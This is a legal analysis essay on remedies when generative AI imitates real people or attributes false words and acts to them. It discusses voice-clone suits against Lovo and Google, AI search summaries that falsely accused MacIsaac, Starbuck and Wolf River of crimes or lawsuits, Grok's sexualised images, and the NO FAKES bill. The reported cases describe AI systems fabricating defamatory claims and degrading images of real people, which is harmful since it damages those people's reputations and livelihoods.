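# Remedies when AI outputs imitate people or attribute false words and acts to them

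## The wrongs, the people involved and what a remedy is meant to do

Generative AI systems can copy a person's voice or face from a short sample and write fluent but untrue text about named people. A digital replica is a realistic computer-made voice or likeness that people can recognise as a particular real person. A misattribution is an output that presents words, acts, endorsements or advice as a real person's when they are not. A remedy is whatever a court or regulator can order afterwards against those responsible, usually money, often an order to stop, and occasionally an order to destroy the system that produced the output. Most of the law that claimants rely on is older than AI and developed in response to newspapers, advertisers and impostors.

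In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, a California start-up, and its two founders. PlayVision sells an app called Bron that helps subscribers research sports bets. An advertisement for the app showed an AI-generated figure with James's tattoos, voice and number 23 jersey, scrolling through the app in a locker room. James's lawyers say he usually charges tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement, according to the Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News. They are seeking a ban on the use of his name, the money PlayVision has made, the fair market value of the use, and punitive damages.

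In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax confronted Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, with an AI-generated summary from Google's search page and cancelled one of his concerts. The summary described him as a convicted sex offender on the national registry, but it did not copy his voice or face. MacIsaac thinks the software drew on articles about another man with the same surname. He sued Google for $1.5 million, the Canadian Press reported in a story carried by the broadcaster CKOM. He ended the suit on July 29, 2026, according to the Ontario radio station 105.9 The Region (2026), so no court ruled on it.

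If the allegations are right, PlayVision wanted James in particular and expected to make money from him. Google had nothing to gain from calling MacIsaac a sex offender. James also knew whom to sue and what his name is worth, but MacIsaac learned of the summary only because someone who had believed it told him.

### Four kinds of wrong

Commercial imitation is the use of someone's voice, face or name to sell a product. The seller benefits from a known person's appeal without paying for it. The person imitated loses a fee and control over what the public thinks they endorse. James's lawyers stress the loss of control, because the advertisement showed him browsing bets on NBA players and league rules forbid players to bet on NBA games. Buyers can also be harmed if they paid because of the false endorsement.

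Working performers who earn ordinary fees face the same problem. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) describes a complaint by the fashion model Francheska Pujols, who had licensed particular photographs and videos to the retailer Rainbow USA. She alleges that Rainbow then went beyond the licence with AI-generated images of her. Two voice actors brought a similar complaint against Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. The legal scholar Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reports their allegation that Lovo cloned their voices and offered the clones to subscribers under invented names, such as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors also sought to represent customers who had bought the software and used the voices.

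In the United States, people usually challenge commercial imitation under the right of publicity, a mainly state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice. Civil-law countries such as Germany have a wider right of personality, which protects dignity as well as the economic value of a name, image or voice. Claimants often add trademark or unfair competition claims, or in Britain "passing off", the complaint that a trader has misled buyers into thinking somebody else is connected with the goods. More than 80 British performers have asked the government for a more direct protection, a legal right in one's own voice, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026).

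Deception matters much less when the imitation is sexual or degrading, because the person shown is humiliated even when viewers know the image is fake. The maker may want money, attention or revenge, and the firm behind the tool gains users. In January 2026 a woman brought a class action against xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images from photographs she had posted on X. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that her lawyers plead defamation on the theory that the images gave the false impression that she had really posed that way. Defamation fits poorly if everyone knows that Grok generates such images. Legislators have increasingly written separate rules for intimate images instead.

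An output can be both commercial and sexual. An influencer who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY says the company posted a deepfake video showing her partly nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. How the wrong is classified affects damages, because a lost fee would cover very little of what she complains of.

Impersonation for fraud has two victims. If an employee gets a call in the finance director's voice and transfers the company's money to a stranger, the company loses the whole sum to the fraudster. The finance director loses some trust among colleagues and perhaps a few weeks to explaining what happened, which is harder to measure. The campaigners behind the British performers' appeal say a convincing clone needs about three seconds of speech. They have a cause to promote, but if the figure is even roughly right,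 a voicemail greeting would be enough.

The person deceived normally sues for fraud, if there is anyone to sue. The person imitated may have a right-of-publicity claim or a claim under one of the newer US state laws on AI replicas, which impose civil and sometimes criminal liability. *Is This Real?*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns companies that their own marketing may copy somebody without permission and that outsiders may copy their executives.

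The last kind is the false statement about a real person, together with words or advice put in that person's mouth. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers sort the text cases by how the error arises:

- The software can merge two people. A Microsoft search summary joined the biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, to that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, with the word "however".
- It can credit a real source with material the source never produced. The Indian news agency ANI complains that ChatGPT attributed to it an interview with a political figure that never took place.
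- It can make up the whole thing. ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that did not exist.

In most cases nobody gains directly from such errors, though the provider earns money from the product that makes them. The errors harm the person named and any reader who acts on the falsehood. The First Nation, for example, lost a concert and had to apologise publicly. The usual claim is defamation, as in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google.

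European claimants can also use data protection law. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was and got a false answer that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and received a 21-year sentence. With the help of noyb, a European digital rights group, he filed a complaint that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. He asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Holmen would receive no money from a fine.

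Some misattributions do make money. The writing software Grammarly sold an "expert review" tool that produced AI feedback "inspired" by real people, including Stephen King, Steven Pinker and much more obscure academics, some of them dead. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. The company withdrew the tool as the journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action. Angwin alleges in her complaint that the tool cost users $12 a month and named hundreds of people, Top Class Actions (2026) reported. The wrong is attributing advice to people who never gave it, but the company also sold the use of their identities, as commercial imitators do.

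### From the developer to the host

Several parties are usually involved when a model's output harms someone. The developer trains the model and makes it available. The deployer offers a product or service built on it. The user types the prompt or uploads the sample, and a hosting platform such as Instagram or TikTok shows the result to the public.

In an earlier episode involving James, different parties built the tool, made the videos and hosted them. Members of a Discord community used a tool called Interlink AI to make mocking videos of NBA players, including one of James pregnant. According to the sports media site Awful Announcing, the tool ran on a generation platform called FlickUp, and its creators had uploaded models built to mimic James and other named players. The videos spread on Instagram, which banned some of the accounts. James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to the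 tool's creators, as reported in 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company*. Another developer probably made the underlying model, since small tools of this sort tend to adapt somebody else's general model.

One firm often fills several roles. Lovo both made the clones and sold access to them. Google built the system that wrote about MacIsaac and displayed the text on its own page, and the person who typed the search did nothing wrong. A firm's role can also depend on the act in question. PlayVision is a deployer when it sells its betting app, but it was a user of image and voice tools when it made the locker-room advertisement. James sued the company and its founders but no toolmaker. A German voice actor who sued in Berlin likewise sued only the maker of the videos, according to Hogan Lovells. The Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda instead took the platform,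 TikTok, to court over videos that he says contain a clone of his voice, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026).

The choice of defendant matters because each party can prevent different things. The user knows what the imitation is for. The deployer can refuse prompts that name real people, and the developer can change the model for every user, though it may never see a particular output. Once copies circulate, the host may be the only party that can still act. PlayVision removed its advertisement after LeBron James's lawyers wrote, but reposts had already helped it reach about a million views, and some of them stayed online, according to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026).

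Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, coded 409 laws and policies on harmful online information from around the world and counted 11 new ones in 2016 and 71 in 2025. The newer ones more often target specific harms, such as deepfakes and intimate images, and more often place duties on platforms as well as on the people who post. The count excludes American state laws, so it misses most publicity-right legislation. They also warn that enforcement can differ a good deal from what a statute provides.

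### Three figures for one wrong

Suppose a furniture chain clones a local radio presenter's voice for a month of advertisements. A rival shop assumes she has signed with the chain and cancels a €3,000 booking with her. She normally charges €8,000 for a month's campaign. The chain's profit that month is €50,000 higher than usual, but the chain was also holding a clearance sale, and an accountant attributes €20,000 of the increase to the voice.

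Compensatory damages measure what the victim lost, here €3,000 plus something for distress where the law allows it. The licence analogy measures the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed for the use, here €8,000. Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit the wrongdoer made from the wrong, here €20,000. That figure comes from apportioning the €50,000 profit, which means separating the part the wrong caused from the part due to other things. In a real case, the two sides would dispute this step most. The three sums overlap, so a court that added them up would compensate the presenter more than once for the same use.

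The order of these measures by size can change completely from one wrong to another. James's usual fee is probably more than a new betting app has earned. MacIsaac lost a concert and says he felt afraid on stage, but no licence fee makes sense for being called a sex offender, and Google's profit from one search summary must be close to nothing. A victim of sexual imitation would not have sold a licence at any price. So a measure that works well for an advertisement may give nothing, or an insultingly small sum, for a different wrong.

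Other remedies are not based on any of these figures. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law for each violation, which the victim can collect without proving loss. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish and deter. An injunction orders the defendant to stop, for instance by taking down a video or withdrawing a feature. Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an order to destroy a trained model because of how it was made or used.

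Holmen's complaint shows why someone might want a remedy that changes the model itself. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story after an update, and noyb links the change to the chatbot now searching the internet when a user asks about a person. But Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains in the model, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Repairing the harm and preventing the next one

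A remedy should put the victim back, as far as money can, where they would have been without the wrong. It should also give other people, including firms that have never dealt with the victim, a reason to take care.

An award of €3,000 compensates the presenter but does little to deter the chain, which keeps €17,000 of its gain and pays less than the €8,000 licence fee it would have owed had it asked her. Even an award equal to that fee leaves the chain no worse off than a customer who bought a licence, and the chain avoids the risk that she would refuse. Only an award of €20,000 takes away the whole gain, and even then the chain can expect to profit unless she is certain to sue and win.

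Most victims do not sue. Harm is diffuse when it is spread over many people who each lose too little, or know too little, to go to court. An academic whose name appeared on Grammarly's feedback may have lost too little for a lawyer to take the case. Someone who loses a job interview because of a false summary may never learn why. The National Law Review reported that the judge in the Lovo case wrote of "ordinary citizens who may fear the loss of dominion over their own identities". Those citizens are the least likely to find a lawsuit worth the cost.

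If only one wronged presenter in four ever wins a case, and the award equals the chain's €20,000 gain, the chain expects to pay €5,000 per imitation and still profits. The damages multiplier is the factor by which an award must rise to make up for the wrongs that never reach court. Here it is four, which raises the award to €80,000. That removes the chain's expected profit, but it gives €80,000 to a woman who lost €3,000, while the other three presenters get nothing. If the factor is too high, firms will also drop harmless features, and may refuse to produce any text about a living person.

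A larger award does not help against a judgment-proof defendant, one who cannot pay or whom the court cannot reach, such as the anonymous caller imitating the finance director's voice. A young company can also be judgment-proof, and once an award exceeds everything it owns, a higher figure does not deter it further. James's lawyers allege that PlayVision's founders courted the controversy because they expected the attention to outweigh any legal consequences. That gamble is more attractive to a firm with less to lose.

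The natural response is to look for someone in the chain who can pay. That is enough to compensate the victim, but to prevent further wrongs the remedy has to fall on someone who could have stopped this one at a reasonable cost. Suppose the company that lost its money to the fake finance director recovers it from the firm that sold the voice-cloning tool. Whether this makes the next fraud less likely depends on the firm's ability to tell fraudsters from legitimate customers, such as audiobook publishers, when they sign up. If it cannot, it will mostly pass the cost on to the legitimate customers.

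## Deciding who can be made to pay: user, deployer, developer or platform

Whether a user, deployer, developer or host must pay depends on what it did and knew. A shop that advertises in a cloned voice has used somebody's identity for profit. The firm that sold the shop its software may only have supplied a tool, and the website carrying the advertisement may never have reviewed the advertisement. In 2025, courts began to decide which of these roles generative AI firms fill. Most of their rulings settle only whether a case may go ahead, so a defendant that lost one can still win at trial.

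### The user, including an honest buyer

The user is the easiest party to hold liable, if the claimant can find them. In a typical US publicity case, the claimant must show that the defendant used their identity for commercial advantage without consent, and that this harmed them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not protect the person who made a clip, but it can protect someone who only reposts it.

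Having paid for a synthetic voice is a weak defence. Lovo, a synthetic voice company that two actors sued in New York, told paying subscribers that they had "full commercial rights" in what they generated, according to the complaint summarised by Judge Oetken (2025) in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. The podcast *Deadline Strike Talk*, produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a Lovo subscription to generate its narration in the voice "Kyle Snow", which the actors say is a clone of one of them, Paul Lehrman. The podcast's makers may well not have known that the voice might be a real actor's.

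If a shop had used the Kyle Snow voice in a radio advertisement on the same terms, Lehrman could seek compensation and an injunction under section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law without showing that the shop knew whose voice it was. He would need to show knowledge only if he also wanted punitive damages. California's publicity statute covers only knowing use, but claimants can also rely on an older, judge-made right that doesn't require knowledge. In Germany, a Berlin court ordered a video maker to pay a licence fee even though he said he had bought the voice from a software provider.

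The shop could then try to recover its money from Lovo. A business that faces this risk has a reason to ask its supplier for proof of consent, and a supplier with no proof will lose customers. That probably works for advertising agencies, but hardly anyone who pays a small monthly fee for a voice will ask to see the actor's contract. If only users are liable, the supplier also keeps its revenue from every user who isn't caught.

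### Firms that sell the copied voice

The actors allege that Lovo obtained their recordings under false pretences. An anonymous account on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired Lehrman in 2020 for $1,200 and promised that his recordings were for internal academic research. Another account, which the actors attribute to a co-founder, paid Linnea Sage $400 and told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lovo later played Sage's recording next to its clone of her voice in a pitch to investors, and the actors allege that Kyle Snow became the software's default voice. Lovo told their lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had withdrawn both voices. The actors say the voices stayed available.

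In July 2025 Judge Oetken let the actors proceed with claims under the New York Civil Rights Law and state consumer protection law, and for breach of contract, but dismissed most of their federal trademark and copyright claims. The law firm Crowell's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* quotes his ruling that copyright does not extend to "this kind of imperfect mimicry". A voice actor therefore depends largely on state law, which varies a good deal between states.

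Lovo also argued that the contracts were void because New York requires a written document for agreements that the parties cannot complete within a year. Judge Oetken accepted that the promises about use had no end date and so had to be in writing. But he found that the Fiverr chat messages met that requirement and that a screen name could count as a signature. People who sell recordings of their voice therefore have reason to keep their chat messages.

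A victim can bring a contract claim only against firms they dealt with. David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, is suing Google over the default male voice in NotebookLM, its tool for turning documents into podcasts. He has never had a business relationship with Google over the tool, and he learned from journalists and users that the voice sounded like him. Google calls his allegations baseless, according to PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*.

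Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026, relying only on state law. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his complaint was really about copies of his recordings, so copyright law displaced his claims. If Google had won that argument, Greene might have had no remedy, because copyright law does not prohibit imitating a recorded performance, however closely.

Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California remanded *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) in July, holding that Greene's claims concerned the product's output, regardless of what had gone into it. He relied on *Midler v. Ford*, a 1988 case in which the defendant had licensed a song and then hired a singer to sound like Bette Midler. Google argued that *Midler* was different because a human had done the mimicry, but Breyer read the rule as covering voice imitation in general.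 He added that copyright would displace Greene's unfair competition claim to the extent that it rested on the copying itself. Claimants who complain mainly that a company trained on their voice may therefore have a harder time. Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss several such suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, an argument that a complaint states no valid claim even if all its facts are true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on October 29 that the judge had overruled it. Greene still has to prove that the voice is recognisably his and, for the statutory claim, that Google used it knowingly. That is harder than the actors' task in New York, because Lovo admitted which recordings it had used.

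If deployers must pay when their stock voices sound like real people, they have reason to record where each voice came from and compare it with well-known voices before release. That costs very little for a product with two podcast hosts, but a service that clones any sample a customer uploads would have to check whether people it doesn't know had consented.

### Answer engines

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. For some searches that included the word "scam", they described a Munich publisher and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reported that the software had confused the two firms with others that really were shady, and that the connection appeared in none of the linked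 sources.

The Munich Regional Court I granted a preliminary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews in a judgment dated May 28, 2026. The court denied Google host privilege because the summaries are in Google's own words, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them like search results would leave victims without a remedy (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges distinguished the summaries from the standard list of search results.

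Not all of these grounds would apply in other cases. If a summary faithfully repeats a false newspaper article, the victim can still sue the newspaper, and the only ground that counts against Google is that it wrote the summary in its own words. That ground also matters most to other answer engines, because nearly all of them rephrase their sources.

In the EU, a host is generally not liable for unlawful content until it learns of it, but a speaker has no such protection. Even so, the Munich order is narrow. It lists each forbidden statement, including the claim that one of the firms kept changing its name to avoid being traced, and rejects the rest of the application (Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's case-law database, 2026). Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, payable to the state. To get damages, the publishers would have to bring a further claim and show at least negligence,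 which German law does not require for an injunction. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, June 12, 2026), so higher courts may take a different view.

The American counterpart is *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit in Delaware, which Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss in July. Starbuck complains of 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented convictions and accusations from a nonexistent ex-wife. As a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The knowledge must belong to the people at Google responsible for the publication, not to the model.

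Starbuck's best evidence is two notices that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 statements. Adams did not know what they contained, but under Delaware's lenient rules it was enough that they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted and chose not to. OpenAI had earlier defeated the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. That evidence showed that users saw warnings about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false.

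Starbuck also relies on what Google's AI output about itself, including a claim that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this for now as possibly true. It probably won't survive the next stage, because software that produces false criminal convictions could also produce a false user count.

If a company becomes liable to public figures only after it is told of a falsehood, it has little reason to prevent the first one but a strong reason to fix it once it gets a lawyer's letter. Private people in the US can usually win by proving negligence, which could make the company liable for that first falsehood. A court would then have to decide how many errors a careful company may let its model make, and there is no agreed figure.

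### Grok and the reach of Section 230

Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. That law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider. The law protects services well when outsiders plainly made the harmful material. A California federal judge used it to reject claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's Play Store, though the claimants may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Section 230 offers much less protection when software writes a false biography that no outsider supplied.

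The suits over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok fall between those two situations. A user picks a photograph of a woman and types an instruction, Grok makes the image, and the social network X, part of the same corporate group, can display it. xAI is both developer and deployer, and its group is also the host. The companies can argue that the user chose the victim and asked for the result, so the software was a neutral tool. Claimants can reply that the woman in the photograph was dressed and that Grok added everything humiliating in the image. US courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, the claimants seem to have the better argument about images Grok made. X would be better protected for images that users made elsewhere and uploaded.

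Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, and federal appeal courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal law. In 2021 the Third Circuit let a television newsreader bring a Pennsylvania publicity claim against Facebook over advertisements that used her photograph. The outcome of a publicity claim against a platform can therefore depend on where the claimant files it.

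The claimants also need a legal claim that suits the facts, and defamation, which the January 2026 class action pleads, fits poorly. The commentator Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI the same month, pleaded that Grok was a defective product. Under that theory, she must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, for example because it lacked a filter the company could have added to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, but she does not have to prove that anyone at xAI knew about a particular image.

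There is some support for treating a chatbot as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI after a teenager's death, so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. But that case involved a death, and American product law developed around physical injury, so it is doubtful that a claim for humiliation alone would succeed.

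The EU will have a similar limit. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, lets victims recover for psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A woman who never saw a doctor could not claim, even if she was humiliated as badly as one with a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

Of these theories, product liability gives a developer the most reason to test a feature before release, because it does not depend on a prior complaint.

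### The NO FAKES bill's liability test

Congress could settle part of this. The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 4591, would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on June 24, 2026. Under the bill, it would be unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also be unlawful to offer a product or service that meets any one of these tests:

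- It is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
- The seller, or somebody acting with the seller's knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

Carelessness would never be enough. The claimant must prove knowledge or something close to it, and the requirement differs by defendant.

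| Defendant | What the claimant must show | How the defendant avoids paying |
|---|---|---|
| User or advertiser | Actual knowledge, or wilful avoidance of knowledge, that the replica was unauthorised | Remove it as soon as feasible after learning |
| Site that mainly carries user uploads | Formal notice or a court order, or wilful avoidance of either | Remove the item, and later uploads that match it |
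| Maker of a tool that meets one of the three tests | Knowledge that the tool meets it | Get permission from the people copied |
| Maker of any other tool | No claim over what users make with it | Nothing further |

The last row is the safe harbour. Nobody would be "directly or secondarily liable" for users' replicas merely for supplying the means to make them, unless the product met one of the three tests. The safe harbour has no exception for suppliers who know about the replicas. If a singer told a voice company which customer was cloning her voice, the company could keep serving that customer without being liable to her under the bill, as long as it did not publish the recordings itself.

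Much depends on the words "specifically identified". They cover a tool built to imitate LeBron James, but probably not one built to imitate anybody whose voice a customer uploads, even if most customers upload strangers' voices. Lovo's library is harder to classify, because the company built the Kyle Snow voice from one particular man's and then hid who he was. Lovo could argue that it had identified nobody, though it would be odd for a false name to protect it. The rule about making replicas public would cover Lovo's own advertisements in that voice, but Lovo would still say that it had permission.

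These parties would have little or nothing to pay under the bill:

- General voice-cloning services, for what their customers make.
- Developers of general image and video models, unless they advertise them for copying particular people. That would cover xAI as the maker of Grok. For X, the notice rule has no stated exception for images that the site's own software produced, so victims might have to complain image by image.
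- Websites that remove a clip promptly after notice, however many people watched it first. The bill contains no general duty to look for replicas.
- The honest buyer of a voice who stops using it on learning the truth. Under New York law the same buyer could owe compensation.
- Companies whose products harm people through text alone. The right covers only voices and visual likenesses, so neither Google's summary of Ashley MacIsaac nor Grammarly's use of academics' names would count.

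The bill may not cover even a fraudster who imitates a finance director's voice on the phone, because it concerns replicas made available to the public. Ordinary fraud law still applies to the caller, but it helps only if the caller can be found.

PlayVision would be at greater risk. It took its advertisement down after James's lawyers wrote, but a company that knew from the start that James had not agreed can hardly claim to have acted as soon as it knew. Although the exclusion for prompt removal does not expressly require innocent publication, reading it any other way would let advertisers copy celebrities until they received the first letter. Section 230 would not block James's claim, since the bill would count as intellectual property law, and a label disclosing the use of AI would be no defence.

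### The case for the safe harbour

The best argument for protecting general tools is that the developer often cannot tell a lawful replica from an unlawful one. The bill allows replicas in news, satire, documentary and criticism. The same replica of a politician may be lawful in a comedy sketch and unlawful in an insurance advertisement, and the model generates it without information about where it will appear. A developer liable for every wrong guess would probably refuse to depict any real person. Satirists would lose a tool, and so might people who want to preserve their own voice before they lose it to illness.

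There is also precedent for not holding developers liable for what their users do. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for copying by owners of its video recorders, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Liability for millions of users' choices could also bankrupt a small developer that had done nothing unusual, and would favour the largest companies, which can afford the risk.

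I would not say the argument fails, but it supports less than the bill gives.

The maker of a video recorder had no contact with the buyer after the sale, whereas a company that runs a cloning service on its own computers deals with the customer each time the service is used. It could ask the speaker to read out a sentence of consent before it clones a voice, refuse requests that name real people, or close a customer's account after a credible complaint. These steps would not stop a determined fraudster, but they are cheap, and none requires the company to judge whether something is satire. The bill already protects hosts only if they remove material, and requires many of them to adopt a policy for closing the accounts of repeat violators. It protects toolmakers without requiring anything comparable.

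State law might fill some of the gap. The bill would preserve state claims about digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, including claims against tool suppliers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers software whose primary purpose is producing a person's voice or likeness without permission. Greene and the Lovo actors could argue that their claims also survive, since the rights they rely on long predate 2025. Companies would probably reply that Congress meant to preserve only laws that deal specifically with replicas. The words "regarding a digital replica" could support either reading.

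### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. Its developer sees neither the prompts nor the outputs and cannot recall a copy. A victim's complaint to the developer therefore does little, because the developer can correct the next version but not the one on the wrongdoer's computer. Rules that make liability depend on notice give such a developer almost no reason to take care, since it can act only before release, when nobody has complained.

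Under the NO FAKES bill, a general open-weight model would fall within the safe harbour. The people who adapt it are more exposed to liability, because someone who trains and publishes an add-on that reproduces James's face, as the creators of the Interlink tool reportedly did on FlickUp, has made a product aimed at a specific person. Websites that store such add-ons could also have to remove them after notice, if they qualify as online services under the bill. That would make the add-ons harder to find, although copies already downloaded would keep working.

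A legislator who wanted to make the original developer liable would have to base liability on its conduct at the time of release. The developer could have tested whether the model reproduces named private people, or left sexual images out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a filter. But users can often retrain a model cheaply to restore what its developer removed, so a careful developer might have to pay for harm caused by somebody else's changes. Many developers of open models also earn nothing from a download, and researchers and small firms rely on what they publish. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that releases a model to win business for its paid services may not qualify, and European courts will have to decide what counts as commercial activity.

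## Measuring what the victim lost

To recover compensatory damages, a claimant has to prove both the loss and its cause. Claimants usually begin with lost work and contracts, which have a price. They then add the cost of correcting the record, the damage to their reputation, their distress and, in Europe, the loss of control over their personal data. The later items on this list have less paperwork to support a specific amount.

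### Who saw the output

Defamation requires publication, meaning that the statement reached someone other than the person it describes. When a newspaper prints an article for all its readers, US courts presume that somebody read it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, and the only copies may be in a stranger's chat history and on the provider's servers. A claimant who finds a falsehood by typing in their own name has proved only that they read it themselves.

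Answers also change with the wording of the question. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI summaries that falsely described lawsuits against it by the state's attorney general. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several versions. Searching for the company's name plus "lawsuit" produced a summary describing a 2022 suit. Adding "Minnesota Settlement" produced a claim that court judgments had returned over $300,000 to consumers, and another phrase changed the date of the suit to March 2024. The company attached copies of these answers and listed most of their web addresses. A victim with one undated screenshot would find it much harder to show what other people saw.

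The activist Robby Starbuck had less evidence when Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss his defamation suit. Google argued that he had not identified who received any of the 22 statements he complains of. Starbuck answered that his children and colleagues had received them, and that two people had asked him in person whether Google's accusations were true. He also cited a figure of 2,843,917 users that appeared in Google's AI output. Judge Adams reasoned that if so many people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the statements in the lawsuit.

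That was enough only at this early stage. At trial Starbuck will need evidence from real readers, and his lawyer accepted that the two people who approached him would have to testify. Google's logs, if the company still has them, would be much better proof than a chatbot's count. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can see a lawsuit coming, so a victim's first letter should ask for the logs as well as a correction.

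### Lost work and contracts

To recover for a lost job or contract, a claimant has to show that they would probably have had it, that the output made the other side withdraw, and how much profit they lost as a result. Wolf River's complaint lists about $390,000 worth of business that the company lost in nine days.

| Date (2025) | Business lost | Price | Evidence linking it to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
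| March 3 | Signed contract for a solar system | $39,680 | The customer mentioned lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company |
| March 4 | Proposal for a solar system | $26,400 | The customer had read online that the attorney general was suing |
| March 5 | Signed contract for a larger system | $150,000 | The customer repeated Google's claims and left despite the chief executive's assurances |
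| March 11 | A non-profit's solar and lighting projects | $174,044 | The non-profit mentioned several recent lawsuits with the attorney general's office |

The March 5 contract is the best evidence, because the customer named the source and Wolf River had already tried to limit the damage. The non-profit may have got its information elsewhere, since competitors were repeating the story to customers, according to the complaint, and somebody had posted it on Reddit. Wolf River can argue that Google started those rumours too, but Wolf River would have to prove each step.

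The company claims far more than these four customers were worth. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its loss for 2024 at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River lost all the business in the table in 2025, so those losses do not directly support the 2024 figure. To prove the 2024 loss, it will probably have to compare its cancellations before and after the summaries appeared and allow for other influences on solar sales, such as interest rates and subsidies. Google may also point to genuine customer complaints, since its summaries cited consumer review sites.

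A contractor that loses a $150,000 job also loses less than that amount, because it avoids buying the panels and paying the installers. If Wolf River kept 20% of each sale, a figure chosen only for illustration, losing the four customers would have cost it about $78,000 in profit.

Even so, Wolf River has a much stronger claim than most. It is probably not a public figure, so it should have to prove only that Google was negligent, and it has customers who believed the summaries and acted on them. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota court where it began, because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The 30 days ran from the $24.7 million letter. The court has not yet decided whether Google owes anything.

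Much of this carries over to people who sell their own services. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, four of Wolf River's officers are claimants alongside the company because some of the summaries named them. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could also have proved a loss this way, since the First Nation that cancelled his concert told him why. Employees are worse off, because a job applicant has no signed contract and an employer who reads about a false conviction will probably reject them without saying why.

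Performers with cloned voices have a different problem, because they don't know which customers used a clone instead of hiring them. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who are suing the synthetic voice company Lovo, could ask the court to make Lovo disclose who used their clones. They would then have to show that those customers would have hired them if the clones had not been available. Most people who pay a small subscription for a synthetic voice would probably have picked a different synthetic voice, so the provable loss may amount to a few jobs at the $1,200 and $400 the actors originally charged.

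### The cost of correcting the record

A victim can use invoices to prove what they spent on lawyers' letters, monitoring search results and contacting customers. A German claimant can usually recover the lawyer's fee for a justified warning letter. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a victim who wins may still lose money overall. Courts rarely award much for the victim's own time, although for a private person that may be most of the loss.

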